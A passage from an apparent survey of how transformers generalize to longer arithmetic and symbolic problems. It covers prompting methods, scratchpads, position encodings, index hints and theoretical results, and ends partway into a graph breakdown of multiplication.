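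| 8 | 0.0% | 50.2% | 83.0% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 39.8% | 76.4% |
| 12 | 0.0% | 31.8% | 74.0% |

More examples could not close the gap. With eight chain-of-thought exemplars instead of two, accuracy at 12 words rose only to 38.4%.

T5 XXL probably scored zero because it stopped after two letters. In the chain-of-thought failures that Zhou, Schärli and colleagues printed, the model instead named the last letter of every word correctly and then joined the letters wrongly. For "pattern, vote, afterwards, solemn" it listed "n", "e", "s", "n" but wrote "ness" instead of "nesn". Because "ness" is a common English ending, the model may have followed a pattern from ordinary text rather than the instruction in this case. Other wrong answers, such as "teyssy" for "teysys", resemble no English word.

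Joining was also the weak point of least-to-most prompting. In a sample of 20 failures on lists of 12 words, the researchers found 21 errors, and in 19 of them the model dropped or added a letter while joining. It picked the correct next letter and stopped at the right point. On the algorithm reading, these are errors in carrying out a step. Chain-of-thought prompting is more prone to them because its last step grows with the list, and exemplars of two and three words don't show how to join 12 letters at once.

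The better result does not show that the model could run the longer procedure by itself, though. It listed the subproblems with 100% accuracy, but the researchers' set-up sent them one by one and kept the earlier answers in the prompt. The model only had to add one letter per request, so it never had to keep track of its place across the whole task. It still had to perform that step reliably, which code-davinci-001 could not do. With twice as many exemplars, the older model scored 19.6% on four words and 0.1% on 12.

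The contrast was sharpest on SCAN, a test in which a model translates commands into sequences of actions. For example, "look thrice after jump" becomes JUMP LOOK LOOK LOOK. In SCAN's length split, the test commands produce longer sequences than the training commands. Specialized systems learn from over 15,000 training examples, whereas Zhou, Schärli and colleagues used 14 examples of translation and eight that showed how to break up a command.

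The command "look opposite right thrice after walk" splits into "look opposite right", "look opposite right thrice" and "walk". The model translates the first as two right turns and a look, repeats that three times for the second, and translates the third as a single action. "After" means the walk comes first. So each translation adds one small operation to results the model has already written down.

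With this method, code-davinci-002 scored 99.7% on the length split. With chain-of-thought prompting it scored 16.2%, slightly less than the 16.7% it reached without written steps. The chain-of-thought prompt contained the same translation exemplars, so the model had seen the meaning of every word it needed, but not the order in which to deal with the parts of a long command.

The model wrote its answers in Python notation, such as `"LOOK" * 3` for three looks, and a script expanded them afterwards. This made long sequences easier to write, because an answer of 24 actions needs hardly more text than one of eight. The expanded sequences, whose length defines the split, are therefore much longer than what the model writes. But the notation can't explain the gap between the methods, because all the prompts used it. The researchers also showed that the model could expand such expressions itself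 with 99.7% accuracy after a few examples.

The model's 13 failures on SCAN involved the meanings of words. In six, it misapplied "twice" or "thrice" to a command containing "around", and in seven, it treated "after" as "and", which reverses the order of the actions.

Unlike last-letter problems and SCAN commands, most problems have no obvious breakdown into shorter ones. On the word problems of GSM8K, with one two-step problem as exemplar, least-to-most prompting scored 62.4% and chain-of-thought prompting 60.9%. The difference was larger on problems that take at least five steps, 45.2% against 39.1%, but least-to-most prompting did slightly worse on two-step problems. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues found that the model could solve almost every problem it had failed if a person supplied the right breakdown, and they remarked that finding the breakdown is most of solving the problem. They also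 found that exemplars of breaking up one kind of problem rarely helped with another kind. The method thus removes much of the difficulty that length adds when somebody already knows how to reduce the long problem to short ones.

### Spelling out the rule

A second group left the whole calculation to the model and changed how much the worked examples explained. Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning*, argued that ordinary worked examples fit more than one rule. Their example was the sum 182 + 376. From right to left, 2 + 6 gives a carry of 0, 8 + 7 gives a carry of 1, and 1 + 3 plus that carry gives a carry of 0. The correct rule is to carry 1 whenever a column's total exceeds 9, but these steps also fit the rules "carry 1 if one digit is even and the other odd" and "always carry 1 from the second column".

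People who can add would never consider these rules, but a model that had only this example would have no basis for choosing the correct one. A wrong rule can give right answers on the examples in the prompt and then fail on new sums, so a model can learn a shortcut from a prompt just as it can from a training set.

Their remedy, algorithmic prompting, combines worked examples with explanations in words, and it derives every value explicitly. The solution first counts the digits in both numbers and writes the numbers out as lists. Then it proceeds like this, in simplified form:

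| Digits still to add | Calculation | New carry | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 8, 2 and 3, 7, 6 | 2 + 6 + 0 = 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 1, 8 and 3, 7 | 8 + 7 + 0 = 15 | 1 | 5, 8 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 + 3 + 1 = 5 | 0 | 5, 5, 8 |

The model was again code-davinci-002, and the prompt contained three such examples, with answers of at most five digits. The tests stopped at answers of 19 digits because longer solutions began to exceed the 8,000 tokens the model could handle at once. At 19 digits, the model got 90.5% of the sums right. With a prompt of plain questions and answers, the best alternative tested, it got 9.5%.

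Two details of the format accounted for much of the gain. First, the prompt gave an explicit equation for the carry, which removed the ambiguity. Second, the final version had the model copy the remaining digits and always take the last one, whereas an earlier version told it to pick out the digit at a given position, which changes from step to step. The designers rewrote the procedure so that as little of it as possible depended on the length of the problem.

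Nye and colleagues' scratchpad also drops each digit after use, but it worked extremely badly as a prompt. Zhou, Nova and colleagues conjectured that its strict format steered the model away from sums it had memorized but wasn't clear enough to teach it the rule. Adding lines that show where each digit and carry come from greatly improved accuracy, as did separating the digits with commas instead of spaces. Three examples were too few to teach the model what the scratchpad's abbreviations meant, though fine-tuning on many sums could.

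The method also worked on other tasks, to differing degrees. Subtraction accuracy reached 65.6% at 14 digits, compared with 16.7% for plain questions and answers. Multiplication accuracy reached 79.7% at seven digits, compared with 5.5% for chain-of-thought prompting, but the exemplars already had answers of up to six digits, so this is weak evidence that the method extends to longer problems. The chain-of-thought prompts are also a weak baseline, because the model itself wrote the reasoning in their exemplars.

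The result was stronger on parity. Given two worked examples of up to eight bits, the model was right on 95.0% of 20-bit strings and about 80% of 30-bit strings. With plain examples, or with a scratchpad like the one Anil and colleagues had used for fine-tuning, its accuracy fell to chance at about five bits, before the strings were any longer than those in the examples. Together with the coin stories, these results suggest that a prompted model's ability at parity depends on the prompt.

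### Did the model follow the steps?

The model might have scored well on 19-digit sums because it had already learned to add in its general training, and the prompt only made it work more carefully. Zhou, Nova and colleagues made two checks. First, they compared the answers with the steps and found that whenever an answer was correct, all of its steps were too.

For the second check, they corrupted the worked examples. They replaced the second digit in a calculation with a wrong one and left everything else unchanged, so that 2 + 6 + 0 = 8 might become 2 + 9 + 0 = 8. Accuracy dropped slightly when they did this in a minority of the steps and fell to nearly zero when they did it in all of them.

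With algorithmic prompts, the content of the steps evidently governed what the model wrote. If the model had used only the layout of the exemplars and supplied the arithmetic from memory, false digits should have done little harm. Errors in the examples can do little harm in ordinary prompts. Zhou, Nova and colleagues cite Min and colleagues (2022), who found that a prompt's examples need not pair questions with the right answers, and Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), who found that wrong patterns in a chain of thought made no material difference.

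The paper concludes that the model follows the algorithm as the prompt specifies it. The near-zero score supports a weaker claim, because a model would get nearly every sum wrong whether it faithfully carried out a false procedure or was simply confused by the contradictory equations. To tell these apart, one would have to work out what answer the false steps give for each new sum and compare it with the model's answer, but the paper reports only accuracy.

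The distribution of errors is better evidence for execution. In the uncorrupted test, the model always added two digits and a carry correctly and copied the previous carry correctly. Its most common error was miscopying the remaining digits of the second number, which happened in more than half of the failed sums. Most first errors came early in the solution, when the lists of remaining digits were longest. The model had more trouble at the beginning of a long sum than in the steps beyond the exemplars' length, whereas a model that had only learned what a five-digit solution looks like would be expected to fail around the sixth step, where the exemplars end.

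The model's accuracy depended on the wording of the prompt. The exemplars use labels such as "Len" for the length of a number and "Max" for the larger of two values. Removing most of the explanatory text lowered accuracy a little. Replacing the two labels with the meaningless "VBZ" and "UXO" lowered it further, and replacing them with "Str" and "Min", which mean other things in programming, lowered it a great deal. The worked numbers still showed what each operation did. Renaming variables does not affect how a program runs an algorithm, so the model was evidently interpreting the steps partly through what it already associated with the words. Misleading labels would confuse a human reader too, but the result shows that the exemplars alone did not define the procedure.

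The skill was also hard to combine with others. When the researchers put the addition procedure into a prompt for word problems, the model got worse at working out what to add. The researchers also tried splitting the work between two copies of the model. The first copy read the problem and passed each sum to the second, which had the addition prompt. On 50 word problems with large numbers, this raised accuracy from 27.4% to 55.8%. The share of additions done correctly rose from 61.9% to 98.4%, but the share of problems set up correctly fell from 70.6% to 57.7%. This drop occurred even though the first copy no longer saw any long addition and only had to mark the sums to be solved.

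### Plans

Someone who knows the method for adding numbers or joining letters can write out every step in advance, but planning problems usually require the solver to choose among many possible steps. A standard test is Blocksworld, in which the solver moves one block at a time to turn one arrangement of blocks into another.

Some Blocksworld problems are nevertheless easy at any size. If all the blocks start on the table and the goal is a single stack, the solver puts the second block on the bottom one, the third on the second, and so on, and never has to undo a move. A model that learned this procedure from an example with three blocks should be able to stack 20, apart from slips.

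*Chain of Thoughtlessness* (2024) tested whether leading models can learn such procedures from a prompt. It varied how general the worked examples were and how large the problems were. The examples used two or three blocks, and the test problems used up to 20. GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 3.8% to 59.3%, depending on the prompt. Written steps improved accuracy substantially only when they were tailored to a narrow class of problems, and the improvement shrank quickly once the stacks grew taller than those in the examples. This suggests, according to the paper, that the models had not learned a general procedure from the examples.

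*LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) also reports that major models, when given worked examples of planning, produced answers that matched the examples in style but often did not solve the problem. The paper offers two explanations. The first is that a chain of thought moves straight ahead, while many planning problems require the solver to explore several paths and backtrack. The second is that the models lose track of where the blocks are as the plan proceeds.

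The first explanation can't account for failures on a single stack built from the table, since that task needs no exploration. Losing track of the blocks could explain them, and would be an error in execution, like miscopying a list of digits. But the surface-pattern reading also predicts answers that keep the style of an example without its substance. Accuracy on whole plans can't distinguish these two explanations, because one wrong move makes a plan fail whatever caused it.

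The advantage of narrow prompts over general ones fits the results on addition and SCAN, where models also did better when the people writing the prompt had worked out more of the procedure beforehand. General instructions for Blocksworld leave the model to work out which moves the goal requires, while a prompt for one class of problems gives it a fixed pattern to repeat with new blocks. Even with that pattern, models did worse on taller stacks, so it did not reliably extend to longer problems.

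## Finding the right symbol in a longer input

Each step of long addition requires finding two digits and the carry, then adding them. The adding stays the same at every length, but the finding gets harder because a longer number contains more digits to confuse. With an algorithmic prompt, code-davinci-002 miscopied digits but added them correctly. Perhaps models failed on longer problems because they could not find the right symbol for each step, even though they could perform the operation itself.

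Researchers have tested this idea by making the symbol easier to find. If accuracy on longer problems then rises, the model may already have had the procedure and only needed help finding the symbol. But most of these remedies also carry out part of the procedure, so the model may instead have lacked that part.

### Copying rows of identical digits

Copying a number involves no arithmetic, so it tests only whether a model can find the right symbol. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction*, gave GPT-3 four examples of copied numbers with four or five digits. The model then copied random numbers of up to 80 digits almost perfectly. But when the number was a single digit repeated, such as 2 2 2 2 2, the model became unreliable beyond 30 digits, even though two of the four examples were numbers of this kind.

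They also fine-tuned a small T5 model, with 220 million parameters, to copy numbers, using 2,000 random numbers of up to five digits. It copied random numbers of up to seven digits well, but it copied only 78% of five-digit numbers made of a single repeated digit correctly, even though it had trained on numbers of that length. Its few errors on random numbers also involved repetition. For example, it shortened 6 0 6 0 6 5 to 6 0 6 5.

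This error suggests that the model finds its place by matching the last few digits it wrote. Suppose it has written 6 0 6 and needs the next digit. If it searches the original for the last two digits, 0 6, it finds them twice, once followed by 0 and once by 5. Picking the wrong match produces the shortened number. In most random numbers, a sequence of a few digits appears only once, so this matching works at any length. In a row of identical digits, every position matches, so the model has to count or track its position instead.

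Matching on neighbours is therefore an unusual shortcut, because its success depends much more on how repetitive the input is than on how long it is. GPT-3 could copy 80 random digits after seeing five-digit examples, which is hard to explain as imitation of those examples. However, it still lacked a copying procedure that works for every number.

Reversing a list was harder for GPT-3 than copying one, and it did not do well on lists of more than 20 items. When a model copies a list, the next item is always the same distance back in the text, but when it reverses one, that distance grows with every item it writes.

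The simplest remedy Qian and colleagues tried was to label the digits, so that 2 2 2 became A 2 B 2 C 2. For addition, they trained T5 to label every digit in its steps and to give, in each step, the labels of the digits it used. The model scored 100% on sums of one to five digits and 0% on sums of six to ten. When they extended the training to ten digits, it again solved sums within the training range and failed on longer ones.

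In the error they printed for this model, though, it skipped a step rather than choosing a wrong digit. On a six-digit sum, it added five pairs of digits correctly, then wrote down the result without adding the sixth. Labels had apparently let the model find the right digits within the training range, but it had learned that a sum ends after at most five steps. It had also never had to use the labels of a sixth pair.

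Another remedy separated choosing the digits from adding them. GPT-3 wrote a command such as add(1,5), and an ordinary program carried it out and inserted the result into the text. Accuracy on long sums rose considerably but still declined as the numbers grew. Qian and colleagues attribute the decline to the model's choice of digits, because the program always correctly added the digits it received. This is some of the most direct evidence that finding the right symbol was itself a problem.

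In the last design, called a tutor, the model wrote commands for a cursor instead of digits: move one place, check whether this is the end, copy the digit, move again. For addition, the copy command was replaced by one that called a program to add the digits under the cursor. With 15 examples of up to five digits, both T5 and GPT-3 stayed at 100% accuracy on every length tested, up to 80 repeated digits for copying and 30 digits for addition. The experiments used a single random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training), so they don't show how reliably T5 learns this.

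The tutor supplied most of what the models had lacked. The cursor kept the model's place, the program did the adding, and the check explicitly signaled when to stop. The model only had to repeat a short loop of commands, and it could do so for far longer than in the examples. So these models could learn "repeat until the end" from short examples, as long as nothing else in the task depended on length.

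### Position encodings beyond the trained length

People tell identical digits apart by their position, and a transformer's position encoding should let it do the same. The difficulty is that a model may never have learned to use the positions in a longer text. How serious this is depends on the encoding:

| Encoding | How it represents position | What changes in a longer text |
|---|---|---|
| Learned vectors (GPT-3) | One learned vector for each position | New positions have no trained vector |
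| Sine and cosine waves | A vector computed from the position | New positions have a vector, but the model has had no practice with it |
| Rotary (PaLM) | Rotates token representations by an angle that grows with position, so that attention depends on distance | New distances produce new combinations of angles |
| T5's relative bias | Adds a learned amount to attention for each distance, with one shared amount beyond a threshold | Large distances get a familiar value but look alike |
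| ALiBi | Subtracts a penalty proportional to distance | The rule still applies, but distant tokens get little weight |
| None | Nothing explicit, though each token sees only the tokens before it | The model has to infer position |

*Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training* (2024) points out that learned position vectors keep their random starting values for positions beyond the training length. Press and colleagues introduced the ALiBi encoding to handle longer texts.

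Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, compared all of these except the learned vectors. They trained models with about 107 million parameters from scratch on ten tasks, including copying, addition, sorting and parity. Most training problems had lengths of up to 20, and the test problems went up to 40. The choice of encoding made almost no difference at the lengths used in training. On longer problems, models with no encoding and models with T5's relative bias ranked highest, ALiBi ranked in the middle, and sine waves and rotary encoding did poorly. The comparison is mainly a ranking, so a model could come first on a task and still get many long problems wrong.

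The model that does best gets no position signal, but it can still work out positions from its attention. If a token spreads its attention evenly over everything up to and including itself, the first token gets half of that attention at the second position, a third at the third, and so on, so the size of the share reveals the position. Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that a model without a position encoding can recover positions in its first layer and distances between tokens in later ones. In practice, its attention resembled that of models with T5's relative bias.

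They then asked whether a scratchpad makes the encoding irrelevant, since it lets a model write down what it needs next. They trained every model with and without a scratchpad on the mathematical and reasoning tasks, using problems of length up to eight. They also varied the scratchpad's format by including or leaving out five elements of each step, such as the calculation, the updated carry and the remaining digits. The scratchpad helped only on addition, whatever the encoding or format.

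Even on addition, the model had to locate symbols in the text. The two best kinds of model attended partly to nearby tokens, such as those of the current step, and partly to distant ones, such as the original question. Models with sine-wave or rotary position encoding spread their attention more evenly over the text. A scratchpad therefore doesn't remove the need to locate symbols, because the model has to find them in the scratchpad too.

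Unfamiliar positions explain the failures of these small models better than those of large pretrained ones. GPT-3 had learned from texts of many hundreds of words, so the position of a number's thirtieth digit was familiar to it. In a preliminary test, Kazemnejad and colleagues fine-tuned models of about a billion parameters, pretrained on ordinary program code, on the same tasks. These models did equally well with every encoding, because even the long problems were much shorter than the texts they had already seen. Much of the failure also remained in Anil and colleagues' padding control, which kept the distances the same. Evidently, a familiar position can still be too imprecise to pick out one digit among many.

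### Labels that were familiar in advance

*Position Coupling* (2024) describes the importance of position encoding for length generalization as an open question under active study. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) argue in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* that a well-designed encoding is essential, but must be combined with a suitable way of writing the problem.

When models trained on ten-digit sums were given eleven-digit sums, they often added the digits right next to the correct ones instead. Writing each pair of digits side by side in the question did not help, because the error moved to the output and the results ended up one place off. In a separate analysis of longer sums, errors were about as common in places with a carry as in places without one. Both findings suggest that the models had trouble finding the right digits rather than doing the arithmetic.

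Their solution combined four elements, which they tested on models that give the answer directly:

- An encoding called FIRE, which adds to attention a learned function f of relative distance. For a token at position i that attends to one at position j, the input to f is log(c(i − j) + 1) / log(c·max(L, i) + 1), where training sets c and L. This value stays between 0 and 1 however long the text is.
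- Random positions. During training, the position numbers come from a range larger than the longest test problem, so that high numbers are familiar.
- Reversed numbers, with the last digit first, so that the model can write each digit of the answer as soon as it has the carry.
- Index hints, a device from *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* that labels digits by place. The sum 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1 before the reversal.

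In the best of ten runs, a model with 25 million parameters trained on sums of up to 40 digits solved over 98% of 100-digit sums. Without the hints, every encoding failed on longer numbers. Model size mattered little, and one model with 5 million parameters solved 80% of 100-digit sums, more than a model with 268 million.

T5 had scored 0% with labels that look much the same, probably because of a difference in how the models learned them. Zhou, Alon and colleagues used an ordered set of 102 symbols and started each training example at a random point in it. Even a model trained only on short sums therefore learned the order of the whole set, and had already seen every label that appeared in longer sums.

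The hints supply the alignment of the two numbers, which is the part of addition that depends on length. The model still has to look up matching labels, add and carry. If it had learned to do this at every length and lacked only the alignment, hints should have been enough after any amount of training. They were not:

| Longest sums in training | Longest sums solved well |
|---|---|
| 10 digits | 10 digits |
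| 20 digits | 25 digits |
| 30 digits | 45 digits |
| 40 digits | 100 digits |

With the same format and encoding, models trained on ten-digit sums learned a rule for ten digits, while those trained on 40 digits learned something much closer to a general procedure. Training on varied lengths apparently helped the models learn this procedure, and the hints did not simply reveal one they already had.

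### Procedures that a transformer can easily represent

"What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?" gives a general account of which tasks allow this. It starts from RASP, a small programming language for describing what a transformer computes. Each operation acts on the whole text at once, and a program can't contain loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. RASP-L, the version in the paper, also rules out most calculations with positions. A program can compare two positions or move to the next or previous one, but it can't calculate where the middle of the input is. Position signals learned on 20-token inputs wouldn't reliably locate the middle of a 50-token input.

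According to the paper's conjecture, a transformer that has fully learned its training examples is likely to succeed on longer ones if three conditions hold. A single transformer must be able to produce the correct next token at every length. The rule for producing that token must have a short RASP-L program. The training examples must also be varied enough that no shorter program, or shortcut, fits them but fails on longer problems. The conjecture is based on the idea that training tends to find the shortest program that fits the examples.

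Counting from one number to another is an easy case. If the model is counting to 5 and has written 2, 3, 4, it looks up the end point in the question and the last number it wrote. It stops if they are equal and otherwise writes the next number. Models trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers were nearly perfect on sequences of 100. When all training sequences had the same length, the models did not generalize at all, presumably because a shorter program could exploit the fixed length.

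Experiments on copying confirmed what Qian and colleagues had found. If every symbol in a string is different, a model can find the symbol it just wrote in the input and copy the one after it. Interpretability researchers have observed this matching operation in trained transformers and call it an induction head. It can be written as a short program, and models trained on strings of up to 40 different symbols copied strings of 50 perfectly. When a string uses only two symbols, they repeat, so matching fails and the model must calculate positions exactly. Models failed on longer strings of this kind.

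The conjecture also explains when written steps help. A loop that a transformer can't run internally can run through the text, because the model writes the current state and reads it again before the next step. Each step then needs only a short program. But this works only if the model can also find the next piece of input. For parity, the researchers therefore labelled the bits and had the model write only the labels of the ones, with a plus for an even count so far and a minus for an odd count:

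| | Text |
|---|---|
| Input | a 0 b 0 c 1 d 1 e 0 |
| Steps | + c − d + |

With this scratchpad, some models trained on strings of up to 30 bits were perfect on 50-bit strings, and all models were when trained on strings of up to 40 bits. Without written steps, models did no better than chance on strings only five tokens longer than those in training. Anil and colleagues' parity scratchpad also recorded the running state, but it had no labels to help the model find the next bit.

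Written steps hurt performance on another task, in which the model had to name the most frequent symbol in a string. Models that answered directly did well on strings much longer than those in training. The researchers then had models write intermediate results in sorted order before the answer. These models learned more slowly and did worse on longer strings, in both their steps and their final answers. A version that required no sorting had a similar effect. The model has to get each written step right, and here the steps required a more complicated program than the answer did.

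In addition, the order in which a model writes the digits matters. If it writes the first digit of the answer first, it has to work out beforehand whether a carry will arrive from the far end of the number. The RASP-L program for this is much longer than the one for reversed addition. With index hints, models could solve longer random sums in either order. But when a carry ran through more digits than any carry in training, only reversed addition still worked. Random sums rarely contain such carries, which is also why the networks that Price and colleagues studied had passed their tests. Models also learned the ordinary order once their training included many long carries, so the failure came partly from training examples that a simpler rule could fit.

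The conjecture is about how models behave, and it can be true even if their parameters don't contain the program. It doesn't predict how far a model will generalize, and finding the shortest program for a set of examples is probably not feasible in general. Later theory made part of the conjecture exact. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 proof that used a related language, C-RASP, and an idealized form of learning. For tasks that C-RASP can express, this learner eventually finds a rule that works at all lengths if its training examples keep getting longer.

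Yang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can calculate, from the size of a program, how long the training examples must be to guarantee success, even for programs equivalent to transformers with two layers. If the transformer stores its numbers with fixed precision, as real ones do, a sufficient length can be calculated, but in the worst case it grows exponentially with the size of the program. Simple tasks may need much shorter examples. Still, these results mean that correct answers up to some length can't in general prove that a model has the right rule.

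### Letting the model see only its last step

Longer problems usually have longer inputs as well as more steps, so it is hard to tell which causes a failure. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* separated the two with a puzzle about rings. The model receives a list of 24 connections between 24 points, which form either one ring or two, and has to determine whether two given points are in the same ring. In its scratchpad, it follows the connections from the first point until it reaches the second or returns to the start.

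The training problems always took six steps. The test problems took 12, but the input still had 24 connections, so finding the next one was no harder than before. The model soon solved every training problem but failed on the test, because it had learned something tied to the number of steps.

The remedy in the paper, called an inductive scratchpad, makes every step depend only on the question and the step before:

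s[k] = g(Q, s[k − 1]),

where Q is the question, s[k] is the state after step k and g is the same rule each time. The researchers enforced this by hiding all earlier states from the model's attention and renumbering the positions, so that the twelfth step looks to the model just like the second. The model then solved the puzzles with 12 steps.

This resembles Anil and colleagues' experiment with hidden distractors, except that the model still had to search all 24 connections for the one that starts at the current point. Its success therefore shows that it could find the right symbol by name. The format supplied the principle that every step follows the same rule, because a model that has no access to the number of steps it has taken can't learn a rule that depends on that number. As in the earlier experiment, though, success under the restriction doesn't show what the ordinary model had learned.

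The inductive scratchpad also let models trained on 30-bit parity problems solve problems with 50 or 55 bits. For addition, results depended on how the researchers wrote the numbers. With random spaces between the digits, models trained on 10-digit numbers could add 18-digit numbers. With a less natural format, which added random tokens to the input and shifted the numbers at each step, models trained on 4-digit numbers could add 26-digit numbers.

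### Copying the whole calculation with one change

A Turing machine is a simple theoretical computer that can carry out any algorithm. It has a tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a fixed table of rules. From one step to the next, almost everything on the tape stays the same. *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* uses this as a model for written steps. Each line copies the line before it and changes only a few symbols. For 4324 + 139, the steps look like this:

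| Line | What it records |
|---|---|
| `4324+139` | The problem |
| `432e+13j (1,3)` | Letters mark the current digits, with e for 4 and j for 9. Their sum is 13, so the carry is 1 and the result so far is 3 |
| `43c+1d (0,63)` | The marked digits disappear, and c and d mark 2 and 3. With the carry they make 6 |
| `4d+b (0,463)` | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| `e+^ (0,4463)` | The second number has run out, so the 4 stays as it is |
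| `4463` | The answer |

Nye and colleagues' scratchpad also repeats the remaining digits on every line, but their models had only limited success on numbers one or two digits longer than those in training. Here, a model trained on numbers of up to 50 digits reached the 98% at 100 digits mentioned earlier. The most important difference is probably the position encoding, Hard-ALiBi. Each layer of the model has 16 attention mechanisms that work in parallel. Six of them see only the most recent tokens, with windows ranging from one token to six, and the other ten see everything but get no position signal. Together they are well suited to matching on neighbours, since the model can identify the last few tokens and search the text for the same sequence.

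Steps of this kind also worked for other calculations. Models trained on numbers of up to 50 digits multiplied 100-digit numbers by one-digit or three-digit numbers with about 97% accuracy. Models trained to fit a simple statistical model to up to 50 data points, one point at a time, handled 80 points with over 95% accuracy. Models also learned the rules of ten randomly generated Turing machines and were almost perfect on tapes two to three times as long as those in training, though they had to predict only a single step.

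The copying relies on matching, so it has the same weakness that GPT-3 showed with repeated digits. The paper proves that a RASP program can carry out these steps for long inputs, but only if no run of n symbols occurs twice, for an n chosen in advance. Random numbers nearly always meet this condition. Two runs of six random digits have a one-in-a-million chance of matching, so only about one random 100-digit number in 200 contains the same run of six twice. The 98% result is therefore little evidence of performance on numbers such as 1111…1.

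Of these remedies, this one best supports the view that earlier models failed at finding and copying rather than at the steps themselves. Index hints mark which digits belong together, while Hard-ALiBi contains nothing specific to addition. A Turing Program does spell out the whole procedure, but so did Nye and colleagues' scratchpad. A better way of copying was apparently enough to make much the same written procedure work on 50 extra digits instead of a couple. The comparison is imperfect because the models also differed in size and training, and the letters that mark the current digits may have helped.

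### How much depends on the random seed

Many of these successes come from the best of several runs. Training starts from random parameters, and whether a model generalizes can depend on the seed used to generate them.

Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained ten models with FIRE on the same examples in the same order, changing only the starting parameters. All ten had almost no error in training and were perfect on sums of familiar length. On 100-digit sums, some were nearly perfect and others got almost nothing right. The order of the examples also mattered, although some starting parameters gave good results in any order. Accuracy on long sums rose and fell even within a single training run.

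In the Turing Programs experiments, the accuracy of five models on longer sums also varied considerably, though less than in the experiments with FIRE. The five models differed only in their starting parameters. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) trained models on reversed addition with numbers of up to 16 digits, and on related tasks, such as addition without carries, with numbers of up to 32 digits. Only some of the five models could then add numbers of 17 to 32 digits, although all had the same training data.

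Anil and colleagues' models also differed from one another on longer strings, but they had different training settings and all did poorly. In the later experiments, the runs differed only by chance, and the results included near-perfect success. So the same architecture, written format and training data can produce a rule that extends to longer problems or one that doesn't. One success is enough to show that a model can learn such a rule from the examples, whereas a failure may be due to chance. Readers need the results of all runs to judge how reliably a format teaches the procedure, but papers that report the best of ten runs don't always put those results first.

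### What a fixed set of symbols rules out

None of these formats settles whether the right kind of written steps would let a transformer learn any procedure. According to earlier theory, a transformer that answers directly can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve, if its components can count their inputs and the number of components doesn't grow too fast with the length of the problem. A transformer that writes steps can in principle simulate any Turing machine. This means that suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them.

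Kraus and colleagues proved that the advantage disappears when written steps must be guaranteed to extend to longer inputs. For models with a fixed set of symbols and standard position encodings, the theory based on C-RASP gives this guarantee only for problems in TC⁰, so written steps add nothing to what a transformer could already express without them. Researchers believe that evaluating nested formulas of true and false statements lies outside TC⁰, as does tracking the order of five objects through a series of swaps and shuffles. A model may learn to write correct steps for these problems at the lengths in its training data, but the theory predicts that it will fail at some greater lengths.

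Parity lies inside TC⁰, so a suitable format can exist. In the one that worked, the model alternates between "even" and "odd" until it has written one more word than there are ones in the string, and the last word is the answer. For the string 1101, it writes "even, odd, even, odd". At each step, it compares the number of ones with the number of words it has written, rather than going through the bits in order. Attention can make this comparison at any length. So steps that work on longer inputs don't have to resemble the way people solve the problem.

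For harder problems, Kraus and colleagues identified two obstacles: copying text that repeats itself, and finding the latest of several entries about the same thing. They addressed the first with signposts, unique symbols that serve as addresses for positions on a Turing machine's tape. They addressed the second by recording changes instead of values. Suppose the entries for a variable b are "0 to 1", "1 to 0" and "0 to 1". A model can find the current value by counting the changes, without finding the last entry. Two changes go to 1 and only one goes away from it, so b must be 1. This helps because attention is good at such counting but poor at picking out the last of several matching entries.

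The same kind of theory guarantees that a transformer with both devices and an unlimited supply of signposts can learn to simulate any Turing machine at every length. The number of tokens it writes grows only in proportion to the number of steps the machine takes. Unlike Turing Programs, this method puts no limit on repetition, because each signpost is unique. Real models can't have unlimited signposts, but they can read only a limited number of tokens, and about half that many signposts would be enough.

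Kraus and colleagues also trained small models on problems of up to length 30 and tested them up to 60. With signposts, models that tracked five objects generalized to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding the record of changes improved the models further. These figures are averages over the best three of seven seeds. The theory assumes an idealized learner, and it is still unclear how ordinary training could achieve such results reliably.

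Like index hints, signposts do none of the calculation. They supply addresses, which a model can't create from a fixed set of symbols. Squared paper gives people similar help by keeping the digits of long numbers in columns, and we still say that people who use it know how to add. But they can draw the columns themselves, while these models needed the signposts to come with the problem.

We can't tell what a model could do before it was trained on a new format, so tests on models that are already trained are more informative here. Kraus and colleagues tested three openly available language models, with 7, 24 and 70 billion parameters, using ordinary numbers as signposts in the prompt's examples. This generally improved accuracy on formulas and on five objects, and the gain was larger on longer problems. But the examples also demonstrated a method, so the models may have learned part of the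 procedure from them.

A test with short programs avoids this difficulty. Each line set a variable to a constant, and the models had to give the final values of some variables without writing any steps. In one version, each line had a comment with the variable's old and new values, such as "node_b: 1 -> 0". A reader could work out everything in the comments from the program, and they demonstrated no new method, yet all three models did much better with them. The models evidently knew what an assignment does but had trouble finding the relevant one. Repeating each value may also have helped, but here the comments seem mostly to have revealed an ability the models already had.

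## Matching fragments of calculations seen in training

Better ways of copying and labelling let some models follow a written procedure on problems far longer than those in their training, which suggests that they had learned more of the procedure than their failures implied. The opposing account holds that models join together remembered pieces of calculations from training instead of following a procedure, so they fail on larger problems when the pieces are unfamiliar or don't fit. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) made the strongest case for this account in *Faith and Fate*. They called the process "linearized subgraph matching" because each piece is part of a computation graph that the model has seen written out as a line of text.

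### Multiplication as a graph

Dziri and colleagues broke school multiplication into five operations: multiplying two digits, adding, taking the last digit of a result, carrying the rest, and joining digits into a number. For 7 × 49 these give the following graph:

| Depth | Values | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7, 4, 9 | The question |
| 1 | 63 and 28 | 7 × 9 and 7 × 4 |
| 2 | 3 and 6 | The last digit of 63, and the carry |
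| 3 | 34 | 28 + 6 |
| 4 | 4 and 3 | The last digit of 34, and the carry |
| 5 | 343 | The digits 3, 4 and 3 joined together |

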